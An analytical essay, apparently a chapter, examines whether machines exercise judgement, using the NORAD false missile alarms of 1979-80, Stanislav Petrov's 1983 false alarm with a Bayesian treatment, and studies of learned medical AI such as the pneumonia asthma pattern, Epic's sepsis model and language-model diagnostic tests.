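At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller still ordered the bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines, so that they could escape if an attack was coming. The display then cleared, and the crews shut down the engines but stayed on board. Some minutes later the display showed land-based missiles coming from the Soviet Union. Then the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles too.

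According to a chronology that NORAD prepared in July, the duty officer at the Pentagon called a display conference at 2:39 and a threat assessment conference at 2:49. The airborne command post of the Pacific Command took off from Hawaii at 2:51. The conference ended at 2:57, and SAC ended its own alert at 2:58. Borning says the alert lasted a little over three minutes, but that can only have been part of it.

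NORAD then tried to find the fault by running its computers in the same configuration as on 3 June. On the afternoon of 6 June this reproduced the error, and SAC and the Pentagon again received false reports of a missile attack. SAC again sent crews to their aircraft, where they started the engines. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo from that day, says that the false data were almost identical to those of 3 June but that this time there was no threat assessment conference. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, later listed one for 6 June, but it was probably wrong, since Hart and Goldwater do not list one either.

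The investigators traced both alarms to a chip in a communications multiplexer, a machine that put the results of NORAD's analysis into messages for the other command posts. NORAD continuously sent these posts filler messages to show that the lines were working. The filler messages had the same form as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. When the chip failed, it replaced some of the zeros with twos at random, so that 000 might become 002 or 200, and different command posts received different numbers. NORAD's own displays showed no attack, because the fault came after the analysis. Its staff had no display of what the multiplexer was sending.

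The system therefore sent a false attack warning through its constant line checks, which were meant to make it more reliable. Without them, a faulty chip would have had no zeros to change until someone sent a real warning.

The chip is the best-supported explanation, but the investigators never showed why it failed. A fault that produced only twos and zeros would not explain the false count of 9,000 missiles on 28 May, though Borning writes that the chip inserted random digits. Engineers found tarnish on the chip's pins, but several laboratories concluded that this had not caused the failure. The contractor, Ford Aerospace, blamed the chip itself. In July, however, Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests.

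### The 3 a.m. call to Brzezinski

The best-known story about these alarms comes from the 1996 memoir of Robert Gates, a former White House staff member who later ran the CIA. Gates heard it from Brzezinski. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he thought everyone would be dead within half an hour. He was a minute away from calling the President when Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed no launches.

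Gates says an exercise tape caused the alarm, which points to 9 November 1979, the date the National Security Archive gave in 2012. Kimball puts the call to Brzezinski on 3 June 1980, and the other details mostly support him. The June alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, where Brzezinski was. UPI reported that the November alarm appeared on screens in Colorado at 3 a.m., which would have been 5 a.m. in Washington. The jump to 2,200 missiles also fits the June fault, which replaced zeros with twos, better than it fits the 1,400 missiles shown in November, though the initial figure of 250 fits neither. The National Security Archive also quotes Odom on the conference of 3 June 1980: "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie".

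June is therefore more likely. Gates was retelling someone else's memory many years later, and he or Brzezinski probably combined the cause of one alarm with the date of the other. Because even the date is doubtful, details such as the minute left before the call to Carter are unreliable too.

### Were these errors of calculation?

Borning lists several sources of failure in computer systems: incorrect or incomplete specifications, hardware breakdowns, hardware design mistakes, software design or coding mistakes, and human error. He adds that failures in complex systems often combine several of these. He classifies the alarms of 1960, November 1979 and June 1980 himself. He does not discuss the alarm of 3 October 1979, so the entry below applies his list to it.

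| Alarm | What set it off | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October 1960 | Radar echoes from the moon | Incomplete specification |
| 3 October 1979 | Part of a rocket falling out of orbit | Probably incomplete specification |
| 9 November 1979 | A simulated attack on live displays | Human error according to Borning, but Hartinger could not exclude computer error |
| 3 and 6 June 1980 | A faulty chip that altered outgoing messages | Hardware failure, made worse by a design without error checks |

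None of these alarms was caused by a computer miscalculating. At Thule in 1960, the system processed a real echo as its designers intended. In November 1979, the displays accurately showed an attack invented for a test. In June 1980, the computers that analysed the sensor data correctly found no attack, but another machine then corrupted the message.

Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, describes a less famous incident in which a threat assessment conference lasted seven minutes, until NORAD found "a computer mistake" in a radar system called PARCS. That could mean a calculation went wrong, but Odom was writing on the same day, while details were still coming in. The officers had doubted the warning from the start because PARCS was one of the last systems in the warning sequence, and other sensors should have reported a real missile first.

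The alarm caused by the moon matters more to the argument about judgement than the one caused by the chip, because only the moon, like the bill for £0.00, was a case nobody had foreseen. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) draws a similar line. It says that mistaken reports of launches could happen again because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions", but that NORAD could have prevented the failures of November 1979 and June 1980. The point about exceptions therefore applies to the moon and the falling rocket, but not to the November 1979 and June 1980 alarms, which people cite most often.

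June 1980 also revealed a gap in a specification, as a defender of the argument could point out, because the designers had not planned for a filler message that turned into an attack warning on its way out. But they could easily have planned for it. Everyone who builds computers knows that chips fail, and standard methods existed for detecting altered messages. One method adds a number calculated from the rest of the message, so that the receiver can repeat the calculation and reject a message that does not match. Borning calls it a grave oversight that such critical data travelled without any such check. Like MYCIN's advice on cholera, the case shows that a system was brittle, but not that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

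### Did the officers judge well in June 1980?

Hart and Goldwater were sure that they did. In their view the electronic part of the system produced false information, and "the human part correctly evaluated it" and prevented any irrevocable reaction. They deny that the United States came close to starting a nuclear war. From interviews with Air Force personnel, they report that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, for three reasons:

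- The satellites and radars had detected no missiles.
- The numbers on the display did not follow any pattern that a real attack would produce.
- The command posts were receiving very different numbers.

A clever program could have used some of these good reasons. Comparing NORAD's report with the sensors' own data, or one post's numbers with another's, is mechanical. Noticing that an attack makes no sense is closer to judgement, because the officer has to know what an enemy would be trying to achieve. But officers could use that reason only because the chip produced nonsense. In November 1979 the simulated attack looked sensible, and officers had to rely on the fact that the sensors had detected nothing.

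Critics of this favourable verdict can point to how long the 3 June alarm lasted. At 2:26, SAC already had a display of the sensors' data that showed no missiles, and NORAD's staff had none to report. Yet the alarm went on for half an hour and rose to a higher level. Hart and Goldwater explain that the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference "as a way of terminating the incident" and making sure that everyone knew there was no threat. This explanation is generous, because if all the posts already thought the data were false, it is hard to see why they needed even the first conference, let alone one that led to an aircraft taking off over the Pacific after NORAD had judged the warning false.

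It seems more likely that the officers were following their checklists. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of a missile attack, whether or not he believed it. He does not seem to have waited to find out whether the indication was true, which makes this a case of a person reacting schematically.

The case for such a rule is that bombers on the ground may have only minutes to escape, and starting an engine is easy to reverse. Hart and Goldwater call the order prudent, and for 3 June that seems fair. The order is harder to defend on 6 June, when NORAD was trying to reproduce a known fault. The officers in that day's display conference took only about two minutes to agree that there was no attack, but SAC kept its alert going for another 13 minutes. An officer free to use his own judgement might have asked whether the new missiles had anything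 to do with the fault NORAD was looking for.

The two readings conflict less than they appear to, because one is about what the officers believed and the other is about what they did. The officers quickly recognised that the data were false, as Hart and Goldwater say. But for a while this had little effect on the procedures, which continued until somebody formally ended them. Nothing terrible followed, partly because SAC could reverse the steps it took automatically. Launching a missile was not one of those steps and needed decisions from much higher up.

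Hart and Goldwater also had doubts, which people who cite their verdict tend to leave out. They noticed "an air of confusion" after the posts had rejected the data, and wondered whether the officers could have handled a real attack if stray data had come just before it. They also asked whether anyone could write a checklist for every scenario, and whether the training taught controllers to balance checklists with sound judgement. The report does not answer these questions. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, adds that the officers were lucky. They might have been more willing to believe the display if there had been serious tension between Washington and Moscow, or a Soviet missile test at the same moment.

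Even when American officers correctly rejected a false alarm, they could not control how Soviet forces interpreted precautions such as starting aircraft engines. Borning points out that Soviet forces may have observed some of the precautions and could have raised their own alert in response, which American officers might then have seen as confirmation of an attack. Pentagon officials reported no visible Soviet reaction in June 1980. But after the November 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had written privately to Carter that such errors were "fraught with a tremendous danger".

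### What NORAD changed

The repairs automated several of the checks that officers had made. NORAD added programs to confirm that each message went out as it had gone in, and an error check that the old messages had lacked. It replaced the filler messages with ordinary test messages that had no field for a missile count. A new display showed NORAD's staff what the other posts were receiving, and an alarm sounded whenever the system sent a real warning. Engineers also checked more than 3,000 wires and corrected the errors they found.

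Staff procedures also changed. GAO reports that NORAD's commander would now release all outgoing warning messages. SAC changed its duty officer's instructions so that, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's warning with the data coming directly from the sensors. This comparison had exposed both false alarms, but the officer had not previously been required to make it.

To prevent another false alarm like the one in November 1979, the Air Force paid $16 million for a separate test centre in Colorado Springs. NORAD had asked for this facility before the alarm but had not received it. Hart and Goldwater note that approvals which normally took 12 to 18 months came through in under two months, because senior officials now regarded the matter as urgent.

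Brown warned Carter in 1980 to expect another false alarm from some unrelated malfunction despite these measures, but said that human safeguards would keep it from leading to anything irreversible. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) told Congress that NORAD had dealt with the faults behind the earlier alarms but that false events continued. NORAD's computers still processed data differently from those of the other commands.

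## What did Stanislav Petrov judge in September 1983?

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at its control centre, correctly told his superiors that the alarm was false. He had less evidence than the American officers of 1979 and 1980, who could compare a suspicious display with satellite data. A study for the Cato Institute counts four false alerts over about twenty years. Satellite data reassured leaders in three of them, but in 1983 the satellites caused the error.

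The evidence is also thinner than for the American alarms. Podvig (2025), a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, writes that almost no documents on such accidents are available, and that most information comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Petrov gave many interviews before his death in 2017, and his accounts sometimes differ.

### A satellite system with a poor record

The Soviet Union already had radars around its borders, which could detect warheads once they rose above the horizon. Forden, Podvig and Postol estimate in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) that the radars gave Soviet leaders at most 15 minutes to decide what to do. The new satellites were meant to extend the warning to perhaps 30 minutes.

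The satellite system was called Oko, an old Russian word for "eye". Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, explains that its sensors could detect a burning engine against black space but not against the surface of the Earth. The satellites therefore watched the American missile bases from the side, where a rising missile would appear just beyond the edge of the planet. Each satellite had a suitable view for only about six hours a day, so watching the bases around the clock required at least four.

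Oko had a poor record. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. The satellites carried explosives that destroyed them if they lost contact with the ground, and 11 of the first 31 ended that way. The software caused problems too. Podvig reports that the military formally put the system on combat duty in 1982, but Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) says it was not fully ready. In the PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical Russian account, the retired general Vasily Lata says that the satellites were still in trial operation and outside the control loop in September 1983.

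Petrov knew the system well. According to Russia Matters, he was deputy head of the department of combat algorithms and spent most of his time improving Oko's software. He also worked regular 12-hour shifts at the control centre to stay familiar with how the system behaved.

### Five launches in a few minutes

Petrov described the night in an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). A siren sounded and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". The system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". A minute later it reported a second missile, then a third, a fourth and a fifth, and the message changed to "missile strike". The Sun Journal reports that 80 technicians and 40 officers jumped up and looked towards his post on a mezzanine, and that he shouted into an intercom for them to sit down and get on with their work.

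He then telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. Twenty-three minutes later, nothing had happened, and he knew he had been right. It is uncertain how long he took to decide. The PIR Center quotes an interview in which he said he called after two minutes, while WGBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017) reports that he thought for five.

Some accounts disagree about whether he reported the alarm. The BBC's article first says that he decided not to report the launches to his superiors, then describes his call to headquarters. Forden and colleagues write that he took no action, but they think the system may have sent its warnings to the General Staff automatically, because Petrov's later account suggests that the staff were calling him for more information. According to an Associated Press interview, published by The Times of Israel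 as *32 years ago, this man saved the world* (2015), he told his commander that the system was giving false information, and TIME reports the same. Most probably, he reported the alarm and said it was false, so his superiors knew about it and could have checked for themselves.

### Sunlight from high clouds

According to TIME, a six-month investigation found that the satellites had registered the sun's reflection in clouds as missiles. Forden and colleagues worked out how this could have happened. When the siren sounded, a straight line from the satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana would have led to the sun. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in every direction, but near the equinox the sun, the missile fields and the satellite can line up so that high clouds act as mirrors and send far more light to the sensor. As different clouds caught the sun, the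 system counted more launches.

Forden and colleagues call this a guess, since they do not know whether there were high clouds over Malmstrom that day. Podvig's history attributes the alarm to software that could not handle reflections of the sun, which is compatible with their explanation.

This would be an incomplete specification on Borning's list of failures, like the moon over Greenland in 1960. The light was real, and the program classified it as its rules required. The designers had anticipated the general problem of unwanted sunlight, and had chosen the view from the side partly because the light would then pass through more of the atmosphere, which would absorb it. But they missed this one alignment, in which the same view made the reflection much stronger.

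The fix was also fairly ordinary. In 1984 the Soviet Union stationed another satellite over the Atlantic, which gave the operators a second angle on the American bases. A reflection that triggered a false alarm from one satellite would not reach the other at the same moment. Engineers later changed the hardware and software to filter out such reflections.

### What Petrov could decide

Petrov did not control any missiles and could not have launched one. His centre handled warnings from the satellites and passed them to the main early-warning centre. The PIR Center explains that the main centre compared a warning with data from other sensors before informing the supreme commander and the minister of defence, who would decide on retaliation. In one interview Petrov mentioned a red button at the control post with no wires attached. Lata denies that there ever was a button.

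Accounts differ on how much freedom Petrov had in assessing a warning. The BBC says the decision was his, but that the protocol required him to base it on the computer's readouts, so he broke his instructions. The PIR Center says he only had to pass the signal on, and that analysing it was somebody else's job. Forden and colleagues say his centre existed to validate the satellites' warnings. If they are right, rejecting a bad warning was part of his duty, even if the rules required him to trust the computer.

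Many people believe a nuclear war would have followed if Petrov had confirmed the attack. The BBC calls retaliation "almost certain", and Buchanan and Imbrie, in *Hitting the Books*, write that the Soviet Union would surely have launched its missiles. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general and expert on Russia's nuclear forces, told the Associated Press that Soviet leaders would have waited for the radars to confirm the attack. Podvig's history partly supports Dvorkin, finding that early warning had a rather limited role in Soviet nuclear operations. Soviet planners had concentrated on forces that could survive an attack and retaliate afterwards. A warning might have led only to a preliminary order that prepared those forces, with no launch until warheads had exploded on Soviet territory.

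The sceptics have the better case because they describe the steps between Petrov's telephone and a launch, which the more dramatic accounts mostly omit. However, they describe what was supposed to happen. Forden and colleagues say it is unclear how a launch would have been authorised at that time, and retired generals have some reason to defend the system they served. The danger was probably much smaller than the popular story suggests, but nobody can say how small.

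### His reasons

Petrov's most quoted reason is the number of missiles. According to Forden and colleagues, he understood that the United States would start a war only with a massive attack, and he decided that nobody would start one with just five missiles. He also knew that the system was new and had flaws.

The strength of the alert made Petrov more suspicious. He told the BBC that a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and that he was not sure it could have passed them all in those circumstances. An officer who knew less about the software might have trusted the alert because it had passed so many checks. But if all the checks use the same picture from the same satellite, a reflection that causes an error in one may cause errors in the others. Treating them as 28 separate pieces of evidence would be the same mistake as treating a fever and a high white cell count as independent evidence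 in MYCIN. The five reported launches were not independent either, because one alignment of the sun produced them all.

Petrov also mentioned that the ground radars had not confirmed a launch, and Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* treats this as one of his grounds for doubt. It was a weak one at the time, because the radars could detect missiles only about 15 minutes before impact, or roughly 15 minutes after launch. If he telephoned within five minutes, they would have shown nothing even in a real attack. The Soviet Union also had radars that bounced signals off the upper atmosphere to detect launches beyond the horizon, but Podvig says they never worked well enough to play a significant role.

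The operators at the monitors may have given Petrov better evidence. He told the BBC that they had registered no missiles. They may have been watching pictures from the satellites' smaller telescopes, which Podvig describes as an extra channel for the system's operators. If so, they should have seen a real launch at once, and the fact that they saw none counted against an attack. But the PIR Center notes that Petrov said in some interviews that the rules barred him from using the operators' information, and in others that it helped him decide.

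His descriptions of his state of mind vary as well. "I had a funny feeling in my gut," he told the Washington Post, in a passage that Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* reprints. WGBH quotes him as resolving not to be the cause of a third world war. But he told the Associated Press that he had no time to think about that, because he had to decide how reliable the computer's information was. Someone who has worked on a program for years may well sense that its output is wrong before he can explain why, but he may also guess and find good reasons afterwards. We cannot tell from the interviews which Petrov did.

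Petrov put the odds of a real attack at 50-50. If he meant this literally, he decided to call the alarm false without recognising that it was false.

That could still have been a sensible decision if the warning was as likely to be real as false, because wrongly rejecting it was easier to accept than wrongly confirming it. If he rejected a real warning, the leaders would lose some of their time to decide, but the radars would still detect the missiles later. If he confirmed a false one, he might help to start a nuclear war. Reporting that he did not know would have been more accurate, but he could not tell what headquarters would do with that answer.

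### The inference in numbers

Bayes's theorem, the formula behind the Leeds program for abdominal pain, shows how much the number of missiles should matter. In terms of odds, it works like this:

odds of attack after the display = odds before it × (probability of the display if there is an attack ÷ probability of the display if there is none)

The figures here are invented. Suppose that before the siren, the odds of an attack are 1 to 100,000. If there is an attack, the chance that the screen shows just five missiles is 0.01, because a real attack would almost certainly be larger. If there is no attack, the chance that a fault produces this display is 0.001. The display is therefore ten times as likely with an attack as without one, so the odds of an attack rise to 1 to 10,000. The officer should take the possibility more seriously than before, but an attack is still very unlikely.

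Now suppose the screen shows hundreds of missiles, as it did at NORAD during the simulated raid of 1979, and that the chance of such a display is 0.9 if there is an attack and still 0.001 if there isn't. The display is then 900 times as likely with an attack as without one, and the odds of an attack rise to about 1 to 111. The equipment is no more reliable than before, but the false raid is harder to dismiss because it looks like what a real enemy would do.

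The starting odds matter just as much. An officer who already fears an attack, and puts the odds at 1 to 1,000, gets very different results:

| Odds before the alarm | After a display of five missiles | After a display of a mass raid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100,000 | 1 to 10,000 | About 1 to 111 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 100 | About 1 to 1.1 |

RAND notes that leaders who see apparently credible signs of an attack may be more willing to launch during a crisis. This is partly rational, since an attack may be more likely then. In September 1983 Soviet forces had just shot down a South Korean airliner, and NATO was preparing Able Archer, an exercise that would rehearse the use of nuclear weapons. The false alarm was therefore more dangerous than it would have been in a quieter year.

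Petrov's own estimate of 50-50 does not fit the invented figures. If the display was only ten times as likely with an attack as without one, he could reach even odds only by putting the odds of an attack at 1 to 10 before the siren, and someone who believed that would not have started a shift calmly. If he started with odds of 1 to 100,000, he would have had to believe that the chance of a false display of five missiles was only one in ten million, which would be extraordinary trust in a system whose satellites kept failing. He probably meant by "50-50" that he did not know.

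The figure of 0.01 for a small attack is open to challenge. From 1981, Soviet and East German intelligence searched for signs of a Western first strike in an operation called Project RYaN. According to the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*, the operation arose from fear of a surprise "decapitation" strike, one that kills the leadership. Such a strike might need only a few missiles. If the chance of seeing five missiles in an attack were 0.2 instead of 0.01, the odds would be 20 times higher.

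A large attack might also begin with a few launches on the screen, so an officer can infer little from a count of five in the first minute. The count becomes a good reason to doubt the alarm only when more launches should have followed and have not.

### Could a program have done it?

A computer could easily have done this multiplication in 1983. Once someone has thought of comparing the size of the reported attack with that of a plausible one, a programmer can write the comparison into the software. This is evidence against the claim that only people can make Petrov's inference. Other people had taught him his main premise, that an American attack would be massive; the Sun Journal reports that five missiles did not fit his training.

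But the program that raised the alarm apparently had no rule that five missiles were far too few. By Petrov's account, the message changed from "launch" to "missile strike" as the count rose, so the software seems to have treated additional launches as a reason for more alarm. Yet Podvig explains that Oko's main practical purpose was to detect a large-scale attack, so its designers knew what one should look like. They may have expected people further up the chain to consider the number. The case therefore supports the claim that computers fail in situations nobody has prepared them for, though the designers could have added such a rule.

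A fixed rule that rejected warnings of a few missiles and accepted warnings of many would have correctly rejected the false alarm of 1983. But it would also have rejected a warning of a real attack with five missiles and accepted a false warning of a mass raid.

Petrov's instructions were to rely on the readouts, but his training gave him reason to think the war they described was implausible, and he had to decide whether to believe them. This was a more general task than counting, and it is close to what Kant meant by judgement. Like Smith with the leaping coffee cup, Petrov took the absurd result as a sign that something was wrong with the system. A program could weigh the readouts against their implausibility if its designers gave it an estimate of its own unreliability. The estimate would have to include undiscovered faults, since the designers would repair any they knew about. They could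 get a rough figure from the record of earlier false alarms, but a new system has hardly any record.

### Would another officer have done the same?

Petrov told the BBC that any of his colleagues would have raised the alarm if they had been on duty. He said he was the only officer in his team with a civilian education, and that the others "were taught to give and obey orders". Buchanan and Imbrie accept his account and call it sheer luck that Petrov was making the decisions that night. CNAS's *The critical human element in the machine age of warfare* (2017) warns that an officer who simply trusted the system could have caused a worldwide nuclear war.

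The evidence for this is one man's opinion of his colleagues, and nobody ever tested them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against other evidence, might have led some of them to confirm the attack. But American officers with military training rejected the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 within minutes, though they had better data to compare. Petrov said in 2004 that foreigners exaggerated his heroism and that he had been "in the right place at the right moment", as Russia Matters reports.

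How much Petrov himself mattered also depends on which of his reasons persuaded him. Any officer who had learned what an American attack would look like, including the generals above Petrov, could have doubted the alarm because it showed so few missiles. But few others could have had an engineer's feeling that the software was misbehaving, so if that was what persuaded him, it was lucky that someone from the algorithms department was on duty.

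Petrov's success does not show that his method was reliable. The same reasoning would have led him to reject a real attack that began with five missiles. He was also lucky that the false alarm showed so few. If sunlight had reflected off enough clouds to produce hundreds of false launches on the screen, the display would have matched what he had been trained to expect, and he would have lost his best reason for doubting it.

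## Do today's AI systems still react schematically?

A rule about the number of missiles might have stopped the 1983 alarm, but someone would have had to write it beforehand. Most of today's AI systems don't need such rules written for them because they are learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on examples. The designers choose the examples and decide what counts as a good answer, but they do not list the situations the system will meet. Thompson and Smith aimed much of their argument at such lists, so it may not apply to learned systems.

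### What training changed

The simpler learned systems still accept only a fixed set of facts. A program that estimates a patient's risk of dying may take in a few dozen, such as age, heart rate and blood tests, and combine them into one number. Training sets the weight of each fact, whereas MYCIN's experts had to set the weights themselves. But the designers still choose which facts the program takes in, and no other fact can affect the result. Such a program would have the same problem with Meehl's example of the professor with the broken leg as a formula from 1954.

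Language models take ordinary text as input instead of entries in fixed boxes, so a doctor can mention the puzzling corticosteroids on a patient's record even if nobody foresaw that they might matter. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, then train it further to give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. The training text contains much of what McCarthy found missing from MYCIN. Many books describe how to treat cholera, for example, so a current model will normally recommend replacing the lost fluid, although nobody wrote a rule for this.

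A language model can also discuss whether a rule fits a case. If you describe the billing program to one and ask what to do about a customer who owes £0.00, it will usually answer that there is no point in sending a bill. This is a problem for the first step of the argument, that a computer never checks whether its procedure suits the case.

A defender can reply that the model has only questioned somebody else's procedure. Its own procedure depends on numbers set in training, which do not normally change while it answers. That is correct, but people may follow fixed laws too, as Turing pointed out. It matters more whether the model detects when the responses it learned in training don't suit the case in front of it. It might criticise the billing rule fluently because many people have complained about such bills, yet give a stock answer about a patient who only resembles the ones in textbooks.

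### Asthma, antibiotics and accidental patterns

A pattern can hold in the training examples for a reason that makes it useless or dangerous as a guide to action. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example, which comes from an American project of the mid-1990s. The project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One program learned readable rules from patients' records, including the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

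Pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than average because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A program that used this pattern to decide whom to admit would have recommended sending these patients home, without the care that had kept them alive.

The project's most accurate programs were neural networks, whose many internal numbers nobody could read as rules. On one set of patients they scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted formula. The score is the chance that a program rates a randomly chosen patient who died as higher-risk than one who survived, so guessing would give 0.5. But the researchers decided not to use the networks on patients. They assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew ways to remove it. They worried that the networks might have learned other such patterns, perhaps one about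 pregnancy, that nobody would find. They preferred the less accurate formula because they could see the weight for asthma and correct it.

When Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to the records of 14,199 patients, it learned the asthma pattern again. It also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to lower risk, probably because those patients get earlier or more aggressive care.

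No patient was harmed, because people who knew about asthma looked at the rule first. But the asthma rule is in one way a purer case of schematic reaction than anything in MYCIN, because nobody had ever had a reason for it. An expert had a reason for each of MYCIN's rules, even if the program didn't store it.

Hundreds of hospitals did adopt a learned system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, an American company that makes patient-record software, released it in 2018. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked it against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, reports that the model missed 67 per cent of these cases, although it raised alerts for 18 per cent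 of all stays.

Epic's own figures had been better. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis differently, using billing codes. This was a problem with the specification, since the model had learned to predict something other than what doctors wanted to know. The model may also have relied on an accidental pattern. It counted antibiotics as a sign of sepsis, but doctors generally order antibiotics once they suspect an infection, so its predictions would partly have repeated what doctors already thought.

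The point about antibiotics comes from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which tested the second version, released by Epic in 2022. The study covered 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems between 2023 and 2025. Across the four health systems, the new version scored 0.82 to 0.92 on the same scale as the pneumonia programs, a clear improvement on the old version's 0.65 to 0.84. However, with the alarm set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, 74 to 87 per cent of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The score needed to catch that many cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. In August 2025 more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

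A model like this cannot check whether a patient resembles the cases it was trained on. "Schematic reaction" therefore still accurately describes much of the AI that hospitals use every day. It is harder to say whether the term also fits language models.

### Hard cases and real patients

Researchers now test language models on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, as the developers of INTERNIST-1 did with their program. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) reports results on such cases for a model from OpenAI's o1 series, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the version later published in *Science* found that the model's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 78.3 per cent of 143 cases and ranked it first in 52 per cent. Unlike INTERNIST-1,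 a language model is not limited to a fixed list of diseases.

A 2025 comparison tested Google's medical model AMIE on more than 300 of these cases. NEJM Journal Watch reports that AMIE listed the correct diagnosis more often than physicians working without help, even though it was given only the history of the illness and the physicians also had test results.

Published cases can make a language model look better than it is, because some may have been in its training text and each was written up by somebody who knew what mattered. The o1 study therefore also used randomly selected patients from the emergency department of a large Boston hospital. It compared the model with board-certified physicians when the patient arrived, after a doctor's first evaluation, and on admission to the hospital or intensive care. The study claims "superhuman" diagnostic ability for the model in all its experiments,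 including this one. But the model was giving a second opinion on patients whom staff had already examined, using the findings they had recorded, so some of its accuracy was due to their work, as some of the accuracy in Leeds was due to the registrars'.

A smaller study of newer models in a lung clinic had very different results. *Evaluation of large language models in a pulmonology outpatient clinic* (2026) gave three AI assistants the clinical data and chest X-rays of 120 patients. ChatGPT-5.2 agreed with the reference diagnosis in 65 per cent of cases, Microsoft Copilot in 63.3 per cent and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in 48.3 per cent. The clinic physicians' initial diagnosis agreed with it in 90.8 per cent. The comparison favours the physicians, because they had met the patients and the reference diagnosis also came from physicians, but these advantages seem unlikely to fully explain a gap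 of more than 25 points.

Such differences may be due to how much information the model gets. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* (2026) describes a test of 21 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus, on 29 written cases. The models had become good at naming the disease once they had all the facts, but were weak at listing the possibilities when facts were missing. This would fit the success on the journal's detailed case reports, but not the Boston result, where the model reportedly beat physicians even when patients had only just arrived.

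An average score also doesn't show what kind of mistakes a model makes. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (2026), eight clinicians and eleven language models sorted 30 written cases into three classes of heart risk. Five of the models did at least as well as the clinicians' pooled result, but that result was mediocre, and the clinicians varied greatly. Several models sometimes confused the lowest risk class with the highest, a mistake none of the clinicians made.

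All these studies measure verdicts. By that measure, some language models judge written cases as well as many doctors do, and perhaps better. The studies reveal little about whether a model can tell when a case only looks familiar.

### When the familiar answer is wrong

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested on a small scale whether language models notice that the right answer is not on their list, which MYCIN and INTERNIST-1 were never tested for. They took multiple-choice questions from a standard medical exam and replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 questions. The medicine was the same, but a model could no longer succeed by recognising the usual answer.

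All six models did worse on the altered questions. The two "reasoning models", the same type as o1, were DeepSeek-R1, which fell from 92.65 to 83.82 per cent, and OpenAI's o3-mini, which fell from 95.59 to 79.41 per cent. The other four lost between 26 and 38 percentage points, and Llama-3.3-70B scored lowest, at 42.65 per cent.

Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models are more brittle than their exam scores suggest, which seems right for the ones they tested in March and April 2025. But no doctors took the altered exam, and people may also hesitate to choose "none of the other answers" when something on the list looks plausible. The study therefore doesn't show that the models lack an ability doctors have.

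Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) did include doctors in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*. They wrote 100 questions in which a familiar detail suggests the wrong answer. In one, a patient on a blood thinner becomes drowsy, which normally suggests bleeding in the brain, but the question also says that the patient has no brain. About half of the questions included seeking more information as an option. Three physicians reviewed the questions, and each one had to be reasonable for a new medical graduate.

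Five physicians averaged 66 per cent, while the best models, from 2024 and early 2025, scored between 48 and 52 per cent. Asked about a patient with amputated limbs, o1 recommended measuring blood pressure on the forehead with a special cuff, which does not exist. The models were also overconfident. When Kim and colleagues put each question to a model 15 times, changing only the patient's age by a few days, it often repeated the same wrong answer.

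These questions come closer to Kant's physician than anything in the exams does, because the model applies the rule about blood thinners to a case the rule doesn't cover. But two facts weaken the result. Kim and colleagues designed the questions to exploit the habits of language models, and a set designed to exploit the habits of doctors might have favoured the models. The doctors also got a third of the answers wrong, and DeepSeek-R1 was reliably right on nine of the 20 questions that most of them missed.

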